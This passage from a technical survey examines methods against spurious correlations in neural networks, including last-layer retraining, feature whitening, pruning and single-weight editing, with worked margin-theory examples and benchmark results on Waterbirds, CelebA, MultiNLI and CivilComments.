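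Better evidence comes from networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on Dominoes, a set of images with two halves. The top half shows the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label and is harder to classify, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network used only the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a logistic regression fitted on its last-layer features with balanced data classified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. For cars and trucks, this worked only if 1% or 5% of the network's training images had mismatched halves.

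### When training loses the core feature

Noise in the core feature can also prevent a network from learning it well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network trained with a squared loss on unlimited data. The label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_c². In training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance η_s². At test time it is only noise. The training loss is lowest when the core feature has this share of the weight:

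α = η_s²/(η_c² + η_s²).

The first layer learns roughly this mixture, and a new last layer can rescale it but can't easily separate the core and spurious features. Suppose η_c² = 1 and η_s² = 4, so that α = 0.8. To restore the core weight to 1, the last layer multiplies the mixture by 1.25. The spurious weight becomes 0.25, which adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to an unavoidable noise variance of 1. If the two variances are swapped, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 5. The spurious weight then becomes 4, which adds 16 to an unavoidable variance of 4.

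The theorems have the same form. If η_c is below η_s, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the lowest possible error. If η_c is above η_s, the error has a lower bound that becomes large as η_s/η_c approaches zero. Ye and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a version of Dominoes with noise in both halves, starting from a pretrained network. ERM training improved the features for later retraining when there was less core noise than spurious noise, and made them worse than the pretrained features when there was more. Waterbirds is a favourable case, since they put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%.

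The core feature may also be present in earlier layers but missing from the last. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on selected features from every layer, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Holstege and colleagues cite both Ye and colleagues and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) for the view that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough.

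### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the remaining network's features for a held-out set that has group labels.
3. Keep all of the smallest group and randomly draw the same number of examples from each of the others.
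4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced set, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.
5. Repeat the last two steps for ten random draws and average the weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Refitting the last layer on the original training data did significantly worse than refitting it on held-out data.

This last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so max-margin theory applies to it almost directly. Gradient descent without a penalty would approach the max-margin classifier if the held-out examples are separable, which they probably are when there are fewer examples than features.

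In practice, people add a penalty or stop training early. The penalty in DFR also changes the norm, because it uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. A feature with ten times the scale needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect on the output. That makes a squared penalty a hundred times smaller but an absolute-value penalty only ten times smaller, so DFR should favor large-scale features less strongly than ordinary logistic regression does.

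### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs group labels for the held-out set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with the network's own mistakes. As in memorisation-aware training, these are mistakes on held-out examples. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains the network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example i with label y_i a weight

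μ_i ∝ β·exp(−γ·p̂_i).

Here p̂_i is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples with label y_i, and γ ≥ 0 is a setting. The new last layer φ minimises

Σ μ_i·(loss on example i) + λ‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where φ̂ is the old last layer. At γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 has 52 times the weight of one in the same class with p̂ = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight each, although their shares of the data range from 1% to 73%.

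Reweighting loses its effect when training on separable data continues long enough, and AFR is susceptible to this. On Waterbirds, AFR retrains the last layer on a fifth of the training set, or 959 images. This is fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the last layer can almost certainly fit them all. AFR's penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and Qiu and colleagues also stop training early.

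The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The ERM and DFR rows come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the AFR row from Qiu and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| AFR | 90.4 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 73.4 / 81.4 | 68.7 / 89.8 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

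Both methods improve on ERM by a wide margin, including on MultiNLI, where balancing the groups before training the whole network had hardly helped. AFR comes close to DFR on every dataset except CelebA. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, has the lowest accuracy under ERM, but the group with the next lowest accuracy is 14 times as large. Any γ that gives blond men enough weight gives the larger group far too much. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the same predictions and labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With balanced weights, the last layer would have reached about 86%.

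AFR still uses group labels to choose γ and λ, but it needs few. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full gain with five labelled validation images, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. With more labels, DFR eventually did better than AFR on CelebA.

Scarce labels are a practical problem for these methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested DFR and group DRO on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts, which they also left in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of a network's predictions to correct it generally did better than these two. The validation data had so few minority examples that choosing the settings of any method became unreliable.

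### Whitening the features

Whitening needs no group labels, even for validation. Before fitting a logistic regression, Holstege and colleagues convert each example's last-layer features x to the whitened coordinates introduced earlier, which use the eigenvectors u_k and eigenvalues λ_k of the covariance matrix:

z_k = u_k·(x − mean)/√λ_k.

New examples go through the same transformation, with the mean and variances from the training set. Every direction now has variance 1, so the norm no longer favours directions that had high variance.

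The more common practice of standardising, which rescales each feature to variance 1, does not achieve this because it ignores correlations between features. After standardising, a hundred features that rise and fall together still have a variance of 100 along their shared direction.

Whitening also favours equal margins, the aim of the margin-control losses. For centred data, the variance of a linear classifier's output is the sum of (w·x_i)² divided by n − 1. Since each label is +1 or −1, (w·x_i)² is the squared margin m_i². The variance of the output is also the squared norm of the weights in whitened coordinates. The max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore solves

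minimise Σ m_i², with every m_i at least 1.

Any margin above 1 now raises the quantity being minimised, so if a classifier can give every example a margin of exactly 1, that classifier is the solution. On the dataset of Puli and colleagues, with more examples than dimensions, only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can do this, so the whitened classifier puts all its weight on that feature. For a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling's penalty on squared outputs is the same as an ordinary L2 penalty after whitening.

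### The theorem for whitened features

With more dimensions than examples, equal margins no longer single out the core feature, so Holstege and colleagues analyse this case separately. The core feature has mean y and variance σ². The spurious feature is γ times a variable with mean a and the same variance σ², where the spurious attribute a has correlation ρ with the label y. (This γ is a scale and has nothing to do with the setting in AFR.) There are also q noise features with a total variance of σ_ε². The two labels are equally common, and n and q grow together so that q/n approaches some ψ above 1. Theorem 1 states that the weights of the whitened max-margin classifier, expressed in the original coordinates, converge to

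core: (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ²/(γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)).

If the standard deviation σ is 0.1 and the correlation ρ is 0.8, meaning the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, the core weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97. The effective spurious weight, which is the spurious weight times γ, is 0.008/0.3801, or about 0.02. The scale γ cancels, so making the spurious feature larger no longer increases its influence.

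The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the n margin constraints by a weaker one, that the average margin be at least 1. The smallest-norm solution is then proportional to the sum of the whitened examples, each multiplied by its label.
2. With more noise features than examples, whitening makes all centred training examples equally long and nearly orthogonal. The solution from the first step therefore gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so it also solves the original problem.
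3. In the original coordinates, this is the smallest-norm linear function that reproduces every label. As n grows, its weights on the core and spurious features converge to those of an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on these two features.

The second and third steps reveal a weakness, because choosing the smallest norm among equal-margin classifiers is the rule that failed in the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The core feature contributed almost nothing to the margin there, and whitening with the sample covariance would give essentially the same classifier. This does not happen in the theorem's setting because σ_ε² stays fixed as n grows, so memorising all the examples requires an ever larger norm.

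The limit can be a poor approximation at realistic sizes. The synthetic data of Holstege and colleagues described earlier had n = 1,000, γ = 5 and σ_ε = 20. With 2,000 noise features, keeping the terms that vanish in the limit gives effective weights of about 0.64 on the core feature and 0.28 on the spurious one, so the classifier should still get most minority examples right. In the simulations, whitening did far better than ERM when noise features outnumbered examples, and its worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples.

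Equal noise in the two features also matters, because whitening removes the advantage of a larger scale but not the advantage of lower noise. If the core feature has noise of variance 1 and the spurious feature has no noise, as in the worked example from the memorisation argument, least squares with ρ = 0.8 gives effective weights of 0.26 on the core feature and 0.59 on the spurious one. The classifier then misclassifies most minority examples, however much data it has.

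### Correcting the covariance estimate

When the numbers of features and examples are similar, the sample covariance matrix has some eigenvalues very close to zero. Whitening divides by their square roots, which inflates directions that contain only noise. In the limit of Theorem 1, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the noise weights give the output on new examples a standard deviation of about 0.1 at ψ = 2, but about 1, as large as the signal, at ψ = 1.01. In the simulations, whitening with the sample covariance performed poorly around q = n.

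Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance and adjusts each eigenvalue separately. These adjustments bring the estimate as close as possible to the true covariance in large samples. On the benchmarks, its advantage over the plain sample covariance was not statistically significant.

### Whitening on the benchmarks

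For the benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues used the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and BERT networks whose features they had examined. They whitened the last-layer features of the training set, standardised them or left them unchanged, then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. They weighted the two classes equally for the image datasets, and always chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy. They repeated this with ten training seeds for ResNet-50 and five for BERT.

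Whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the gain was 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and 23.6 over standardising, so standardising alone lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Average accuracy over groups also rose on both image datasets, so the minority groups did not gain at the expense of the others.

Newer networks gave similar results. With a vision transformer pretrained without labels (DINO ViT-B/16), whitening again worked better than no preprocessing on both image datasets, though standardising now did about as well on CelebA. With DeBERTa-v3-base on MultiNLI, whitening again made little difference. Each comparison used three seeds.

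Whitening adds less to methods that already correct the last layer. Holstege and colleagues combined it with DFR, AFR and NeuronTune, which deletes features associated with mistakes. Whitening improved the worst-group accuracy of DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. The other differences were insignificant, except that NeuronTune lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. Their explanation is that these methods already move the classifier away from high-variance directions. Scarce data may also have contributed to DFR's improvement on Waterbirds. The validation set had the same correlation as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample had 52 images for 2,048 features.

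Whitening can help in this way only if the spurious feature lies along high-variance directions, and the procedure does not check whether it does. On DecoyMNIST, for example, the preference for large-scale features probably protects the core feature, and whitening would remove that protection.

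## Deleting features, units or weights from a trained network

Retraining or whitening the last layer changes how much weight a spurious feature gets but leaves the feature in the network. Deletion removes the units, weights or directions that carry it. The usual argument for deletion, that a smaller network has less capacity for shortcuts, needs more steps when made in terms of margins and norms.

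### Margins and norms after a deletion

Deleting a feature fixes its weight at zero. The classifier then has fewer ways to give every training example a margin of 1, so the smallest norm that does so can only rise or stay the same. The largest normalised margin can only fall or stay the same. Any benefit must therefore appear in the margins on new examples:

1. Deletion rules out the low-norm solution that relies on the shortcut.
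2. If the core feature remains, the classifier can use it, memorise more examples, or do some of both.
3. If using the core feature takes a smaller norm than memorising, the core contribution c grows. The margin on a new minority example goes from c − s to the new, larger c.

Step 3 can fail. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples from the dataset of Puli and colleagues, the smallest-norm classifier relied mainly on the shortcut and got only 0.04 of each margin from the core feature. Without the shortcut, it has to memorise 1 − c on every example, so its squared norm is about

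c² + (1 − c)²·1,000/10,000,

which is smallest at c ≈ 0.09. Accuracy on new examples is then about 62% in every group. Minority accuracy has risen from almost zero, but majority accuracy has fallen from almost 100%, and the squared norm has more than doubled. If memorising were impossible, c would be 1 and the classifier would make no errors.

### Units that are active on mistakes

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) deletes units from the features that feed the last layer of a trained network. For each unit and class, it takes the median activation on misclassified held-out examples and subtracts the median on correctly classified ones. It sets a unit to zero if this difference is positive for any class, then retrains the last layer on class-balanced batches. The method needs no group labels, even for choosing between models.

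Their Theorem 4.2 justifies the score for a linear network trained with a squared loss on labels ±μ. Most mistakes are minority examples, on which the spurious feature has the wrong sign, so a unit with spurious weight g has a score of about −2μg for the label +μ and about +2μg for the label −μ. The method pools the units it finds for either class, so in this linear model it would delete every unit with a spurious component, along with any core information in that unit. Zheng and colleagues actually take the absolute values of the activations first, which the theorem does not cover.

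Theorem 4.3 states that deletion and retraining bring the network closer to the unbiased solution. The total weight on the spurious feature stays the same, and only the core weight improves. Suppose the core noise has variance 1, the spurious noise has variance 0.1 and nearly all examples belong to the majority. The trained network then has a weight of about 0.09 on the core feature and 0.91 on the spurious one. Even if the core weight rose to 1, the average margin on minority examples would be barely positive.

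The theorem also assumes that the core and spurious weights are about equal within each unit. Taken literally, this assumption makes the two totals equal for any last layer, which contradicts the values of 0.09 and 0.91. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

Zheng and colleagues compared the full method with class-balanced retraining alone. Deletion raised worst-group accuracy from 82.7% to 92.2% on Waterbirds, from 53.9% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 63.4% to 72.1% on MultiNLI, but only from 81.5% to 82.4% on CivilComments. When they used training examples instead of held-out ones to find the units, accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, probably because the network had memorised many of its training examples.

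They also tried shrinking the chosen activations instead of deleting them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with no change, 71.5% when they multiplied the activations by 0.2, and 87.3% when they deleted them. If the norm determined the last layer, shrinking should have helped, because using the shrunken features requires a larger norm. But if the data are not separable and any penalty is weak, logistic regression can compensate by enlarging the weights. Deletion seems to have worked here by making the features unavailable.

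### A subnetwork without the shortcut

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of spuriousity*, remove about half of the network's weights. Their method, PruSC, assumes that a trained network places images with the same spurious attribute close together in feature space. It works as follows:

1. Group the training images into clusters by their last-layer features.
2. Draw a class-balanced subset of about 10% of the training set. Include every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class.
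3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask that keeps or removes each one. The loss combines classification, a penalty on the weights kept and a contrastive term. This last term pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images within a cluster.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the subset for a few epochs.

PruSC needs no group labels at any stage. To check the assumption about clusters, Le and colleagues measured how often the images in a CelebA cluster shared its most common gender, and found 96.5% to 97.8%. This is weak evidence, because clusters that separated only hair colour would match gender about 96% of the time. In the training set they list, 92% of the women are blond, compared with 24% in the usual version, and 98% of the men are not blond. Clustering can also fail to find groups when minorities are tiny. Delzer and Bender found that Spectral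 Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of a network's decisions, struggled with severe imbalance and complex features.

The argument from capacity and margins comes from a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A full network learned a nearly straight boundary that depended mostly on one coordinate. Randomly masking half the weights produced a curved boundary, and Le and colleagues describe its margins as large when the contrastive term was also used. They show this only in a picture, without measuring margins or norms.

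Their experiments on CelebA with a ResNet-18 suggest that lower capacity alone does not help. Worst-group accuracy was 50.2% for the original network and 89.6% for the full method. Pruning and fine-tuning without the contrastive term gave 41.8%, and pruning with that term but without fine-tuning gave 43.7%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the subset, without pruning, gave 78.9%, so most of the gain did not require deletion. Adding pruning with the contrastive term raised accuracy by about 11 points more.

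### Pruning during training

In *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) prune the network while it trains. They assume that the network fits low-loss examples through the spurious feature. When an example's loss falls below a threshold, they add a penalty on its feature maps. This weakens the parts of the network that respond to the example, and the directions with the smallest singular values then drop out. The method needs no group labels, although the formula for the threshold includes the majority and minority shares of the data.

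They treat the network as linear and derive an approximate gap between majority and minority losses, which grows with the difference between the squares of the two groups' shares. They also observed lower majority losses throughout training, but neither result concerns margins. If the spurious feature has a large scale, the penalty must shrink it a lot before it is among the smallest singular values. The same penalty also acts on the core features of the low-loss examples. According to a lemma in the paper, the network should keep learning those features if the penalty stays below a certain limit, but the lemma assumes that the spurious features of majority and minority examples are orthogonal.

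Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy on images with random backgrounds, not worst-group accuracy. Accuracy rose from 62.2% with ERM to 84.3% with their method on digits with coloured backgrounds, from 59.2% to 61.0% on objects with coloured backgrounds, and from 27.4% to 28.4% on objects in real scenes. On the digits, an earlier pruning method that does not target spurious features reached 81.0%.

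### Changing one weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one last-layer weight per class. They copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background. A score based on activations and gradients then picks the connection that matters most for this attribute. In the original network, they replace that connection's weight w_j with

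(1 − r)·w_j − r·(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1)/w_j,

where w is the weight vector for the class and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit.

The paper's Theorem 2 proves that at r = 1 the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one. The paper assumes that this stops the network from using the spurious feature. The edit sets the weight to zero only at r = w_j²/(‖w‖² + 1), and any larger r reverses the weight's sign, so the edit is not really a deletion. If ‖w‖ = 1 and w_j = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at r = 0.005. In this example, at r = 0.13, apparently the best value on Waterbirds, the weight becomes −2.5 and the norm rises to 2.7. The argument from smaller norms therefore doesn't apply, and a more likely explanation is that the edited weight counteracts the shortcut.

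Hakemi and colleagues' method requires data labelled with the spurious attribute, but this need not be the original training data. They choose r by monitoring the worst group's accuracy, which requires group labels for some data, although they list the method as not requiring group annotations.

For the three methods with worst-group results, accuracy rose as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Another dataset |
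|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronTune | 72.6 → 92.5 | 47.2 → 87.3 | MultiNLI: 67.9 → 72.5 |
| PruSC | 63.3 → 79.8 | 49.7 → 89.7 | ISIC: 34.4 → 75.1 |
| Single-weight editing | 75.3 → 93.2 | 48.8 → 84.9 | MetaShift: 62.1 → 78.3 |

For the result in its row, NeuronTune uses half of the validation set to find the units and the other half to retrain the last layer. Le and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in each class, so a method that trains on it can benefit without group labels. PruSC does not train on it. They also suspect that PruSC's small subset leaves out information needed to recognise some birds. On ISIC, the worst group, malignant cases with coloured patches, was absent from training.

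### Proofs, measurements and assumptions

None of the four papers establishes the whole argument from deletion to larger minority margins:

| Step | NeuronTune | PruSC | SFP | Single-weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target carries the spurious feature | Proved for a linear model | Assumed, with weak evidence from clusters | Derived approximately for a linear model | Assumed from the score |
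| Enough of the core feature remains | Assumed | Assumed | Derived under an orthogonality assumption | Assumed |
| The change improves accuracy | Measured | Measured, together with fine-tuning | Measured on average accuracy | Measured |
| The shortcut had the smaller norm | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Minority margins rise | Not measured | Shown only in a toy picture | Not measured | Not measured |

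The accuracy gains are evidence that these interventions can work, but other explanations fit the gains equally well. For example, the last layer may have learned to use different features, regardless of their norms.

### When removing a feature raises the error

The preference for small norms can also make deletion harmful. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for noiseless linear regression, where the core features z determine both the label and the spurious feature s. Their model is the one with the smallest norm that fits the training data exactly, so the theory concerns squared error instead of margins.

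The simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the true label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example is z = (1, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the smallest-norm fit is 2z₁, with a squared norm of 4. With s, the model can split the weight evenly between z₁ and s, which lowers the squared norm to 2. It then predicts

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

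Both models get z₁ right. The training example carried no information about z₂, whose true weight is 2, so the model without s is wrong by 2 on it. The feature s happens to supply some of that information, and the model with s is wrong by |α − 2|. The spurious feature therefore lowers the error for any α between 0 and 4 and eliminates it at α = 2.

In general, let θ contain the true weights of the label and β those of s, and let Π project onto the directions that occur in the training data. The model without s learns Πθ. The model with s gives it the weight

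w = θᵀΠβ/(1 + βᵀΠβ)

and predicts as if its weights on z were Πθ + w(I − Π)β. It thus fills in the unseen directions with a multiple of β. This helps if β resembles θ in those directions and w is not too large. Whether it does depends on how the core features vary in training and test data. Balancing the training set so that s and the label are independent does not settle the question, because s can still get weight and still help or hurt.

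The effect can differ between groups. If θ = (2, 2, 2), β = (1, 2, −2) and the training example is (1, 0, 0), the model with s has effective weights (2, 2, −2), while the model without s has (2, 0, 0). Removing s therefore hurts groups that vary mostly in the second feature and helps those that vary mostly in the third. If the two vary independently around zero, keeping s gives the lower error when the second feature's variance is more than three times the third's. (The paper's condition puts the factor of three on the wrong variance.)

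Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In an example with two spurious features, each has a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

### Self-training as a remedy

Khani and Liang propose keeping the information in s without using s as an input. They train a model with s and use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples. They then train a model without s on both the original and the newly labelled data. In their linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the model with s, but its predictions don't change when only s changes.

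They tested this with a small neural network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs. The task was to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Photographs | Share | With earrings feature | Without it | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
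| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the earrings feature lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. The experiment therefore supports deletion if the goal is worst-group accuracy. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst-group gain, although the linear theory predicts that the self-trained model would have the same group errors as the model with the feature.

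On pairs of handwritten digits, where the right-hand digit is a shortcut for predicting the left-hand one, the trade-off was less favourable. For pairs with different digits, accuracy was 53.4% with the shortcut, 64.1% without it and 56.7% with self-training. Average accuracy was 92.7%, 92.1% and 92.7%, respectively. The difference between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts, because more data leave fewer unseen directions in which the norm determines the model.

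## Tests of the margin account in trained networks

Many arguments for reweighting, retraining and deletion assume that training favours the classifier with the largest normalised margin. Hill and colleagues tested this assumption for the last layer, where the theory applies most directly. They measured how far the layer's weights were from the max-margin solution and checked whether a group's margins predicted its test accuracy.

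### A hypothesis about retraining

They set out to explain a puzzling result. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had reported in 2023 that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set. The proposed explanation combined the max-margin bias with neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of all the training examples in a class converge to the class mean:

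1. During ERM training, each class's features collapse to their mean, which mostly reflects the majority group.
2. The last layer learns to separate these means, so it relies on the spurious feature.
3. The features of held-out examples don't collapse, because the network never trained on them.
4. Gradient descent on the held-out features therefore approaches a max-margin classifier that relies less on the spurious feature.

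Step 4 conflicts with the memorisation argument, in which a max-margin classifier trained on imbalanced data relies on the spurious feature. Hill and colleagues based the step on a result from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who showed that the max-margin classifier can ignore the spurious feature if the data have suitable tails.

### Collapse in standard training

To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used a ratio called NC₁. With two classes, it reduces to

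NC₁ = 2·(variance within classes along the line between the class means)/(distance between the class means)².

The measure of collapse would reach zero if collapse were complete. In a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and in BERT on the two text datasets, it fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other.

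This is evidence against step 1, but the features seem to have been measured too early in the network. The ResNet-50 features had 100,352 dimensions, which is 49 times the 2,048 that reach the last layer. The network averages the features over 49 image positions before the last layer, and these averages could collapse even if the measured features don't.

The measurement is also noisier than the paper suggests. The paper estimates NC₁ from random vectors, using ten for the image datasets, and argues that the estimate becomes more precise as the number of features grows. But with two classes, the relative standard error is at least √(2/10), or about 45%, regardless of the number of features. A full collapse should still be visible, because it would shrink the estimate and its error together.

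### Distance from the max-margin classifier

Next, Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer without a penalty, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They compared its direction with that of a max-margin classifier fitted to the same held-out features. The two directions still differed on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments after ten times the usual number of steps.

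This run took ten times as many steps as usual, but its learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.01 in the paper's other retraining experiments. Each step was therefore a tenth as long, and the total amount of training was about the same. The result is good evidence that ordinary last-layer retraining stops short of the max-margin limit, but weak evidence about what much longer training would do.

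The max-margin limit exists only if a linear classifier can separate the held-out data perfectly, so it may not exist on every dataset. It almost certainly exists on Waterbirds, where there are fewer held-out images than last-layer features. The held-out set for CivilComments has about 22,600 comments, some of them ambiguous, and BERT's last layer has only 768 features, so perfect separation is very unlikely. Logistic regression then has a finite solution that need not point in a max-margin direction, and a gap between the two does not indicate slow convergence.

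### Group margins and group accuracy

Hill and colleagues then correlated each group's smallest margin on the held-out set with its test accuracy. They repeated the test on the image datasets with Swin-Tiny, a small transformer.

| Network and dataset | Correlations, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| BERT, CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 |
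| BERT, MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Swin-Tiny, Waterbirds | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Swin-Tiny, CelebA | 0.30 to 0.47 |

They conclude that the smallest margin does not predict group accuracy well, but they computed the correlations over three random seeds, which is too few to settle the matter. If that means three data points per group, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 two-thirds of the time.

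The paper's definition of the margin is another problem. It takes the minimum over only the correctly classified examples, so fixing a mistake can lower that minimum. Suppose a group has three examples with margins of −0.2, 0.5 and 2. The smallest margin among the correct ones is 0.5. If all three margins rise by 0.25, accuracy goes from 67% to 100%, but the smallest margin falls to 0.05. The paper also doesn't divide the margin by the norm of the weights.

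Even a perfect max-margin classifier might fail this test, because the last layer was trained on the held-out examples, and their margins are therefore training margins for that layer. In the worked example with 1,000 training examples, both groups have the same smallest training margin but very different test errors. The low correlations matter more for the generalisation bounds, which use a group's training margins to limit its test error.

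### The balance of the held-out set

Hill and colleagues propose instead that retraining helps because the held-out set usually has better group balance than the training set. To test this, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in each set separately, between 0.05 and 1, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% of it followed by retraining on the other 20%.

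Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and worst-group accuracy dropped when it had the lower ratio. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because accuracy decreased as the groups approached equal size.

They also report that worst-group accuracy after retraining correlates strongly with worst-group accuracy under ERM, with average correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.80 on MultiNLI. They list one coefficient for each held-out ratio, which suggests that each measures the correlation as the ratio in the ERM training set varies. If so, a high value means that the balance of the ERM training set still matters after retraining. The direct comparison of ratios is better evidence for their explanation than these correlations are.

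The same pattern held on the benchmarks with their standard group sizes. Without class balancing, retraining on a held-out set with the same group ratio was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. The improvements reported in 2023 had other causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, the way classes were balanced in training had weakened the ERM networks, so retraining had more room to improve on them. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where 599 of the 1,199 images belong to minority groups.

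None of this contradicts the memorisation argument, in which balancing the groups also weakens the shortcut. That argument implies that a max-margin bias does not correct a biased classifier without better data, and Hill and colleagues likewise rejected the idea that it does. They did not establish how better balance changes the weights on the core and spurious features.

One of their other experiments supports the margin account. They trained whole networks while balancing the groups in three ways: discarding examples, sampling small groups more often, or giving them more weight in the loss. With the last two methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments dropped sharply as training went on. Discarding examples did not cause this drop on CelebA. Theory predicts this difference, because the effect of reweighting fades during training, while the effect of discarding examples lasts.

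### How the shortcut gets ahead

If ordinary training stops well before the max-margin limit, the order in which a network learns its features may explain more than the limit does. The dataset with four kinds of example from the discussion of feature scale shows how this works. The core feature equals the label, the spurious feature is ±B, and a share p of the examples is in the majority. With the logistic loss and very small steps, the contributions c and s of the two features to a majority margin grow at the rates

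dc/dt = p·σ(−(c + s)) + (1 − p)·σ(−(c − s))

ds/dt = B²·[p·σ(−(c + s)) − (1 − p)·σ(−(c − s))],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each σ term is the pull of an example, which shrinks as its margin grows. All examples pull the core contribution up, while minority examples pull the spurious one down.

With p = 0.95 and B = 2, the core contribution c starts growing at a rate of 0.5 and the spurious contribution s at 1.8. The majority margin reaches 1 at about t = 0.6. The minority margin, c − s, first falls to about −1.1 and becomes positive only at about t = 20, which takes roughly 30 times as long.

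Much of the delay comes from gradient starvation, in which a network learns other features more slowly once one feature fits most examples. If the model used only the shortcut, s would stop growing at ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.9. The gradient for the core feature would then be 0.095, about a fifth of its initial value. Half of that would come from the minority examples, which make up only 5% of the data.

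Later in training, the core contribution grows like log t, while the spurious contribution settles at half of ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.5. The ratio of spurious to core falls only from about 0.24 at t = 1,000 to 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. This slow decline is the statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described. The max-margin classifier for these data has s = 0, so a preference for large margins can't explain the remaining reliance on the shortcut. This reliance causes no errors here after t = 20, but it could cause many if the core feature were noisy.

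Fazla and Hashemi obtain the same initial rates for a very wide network, with feature strengths β_c and β_s in place of 1 and B². They also analyse the acceleration of learning. For a model whose output starts at zero, the rates above imply that the core feature's growth rate initially falls by a fraction

(β_c + β_s(2p − 1)²)/4

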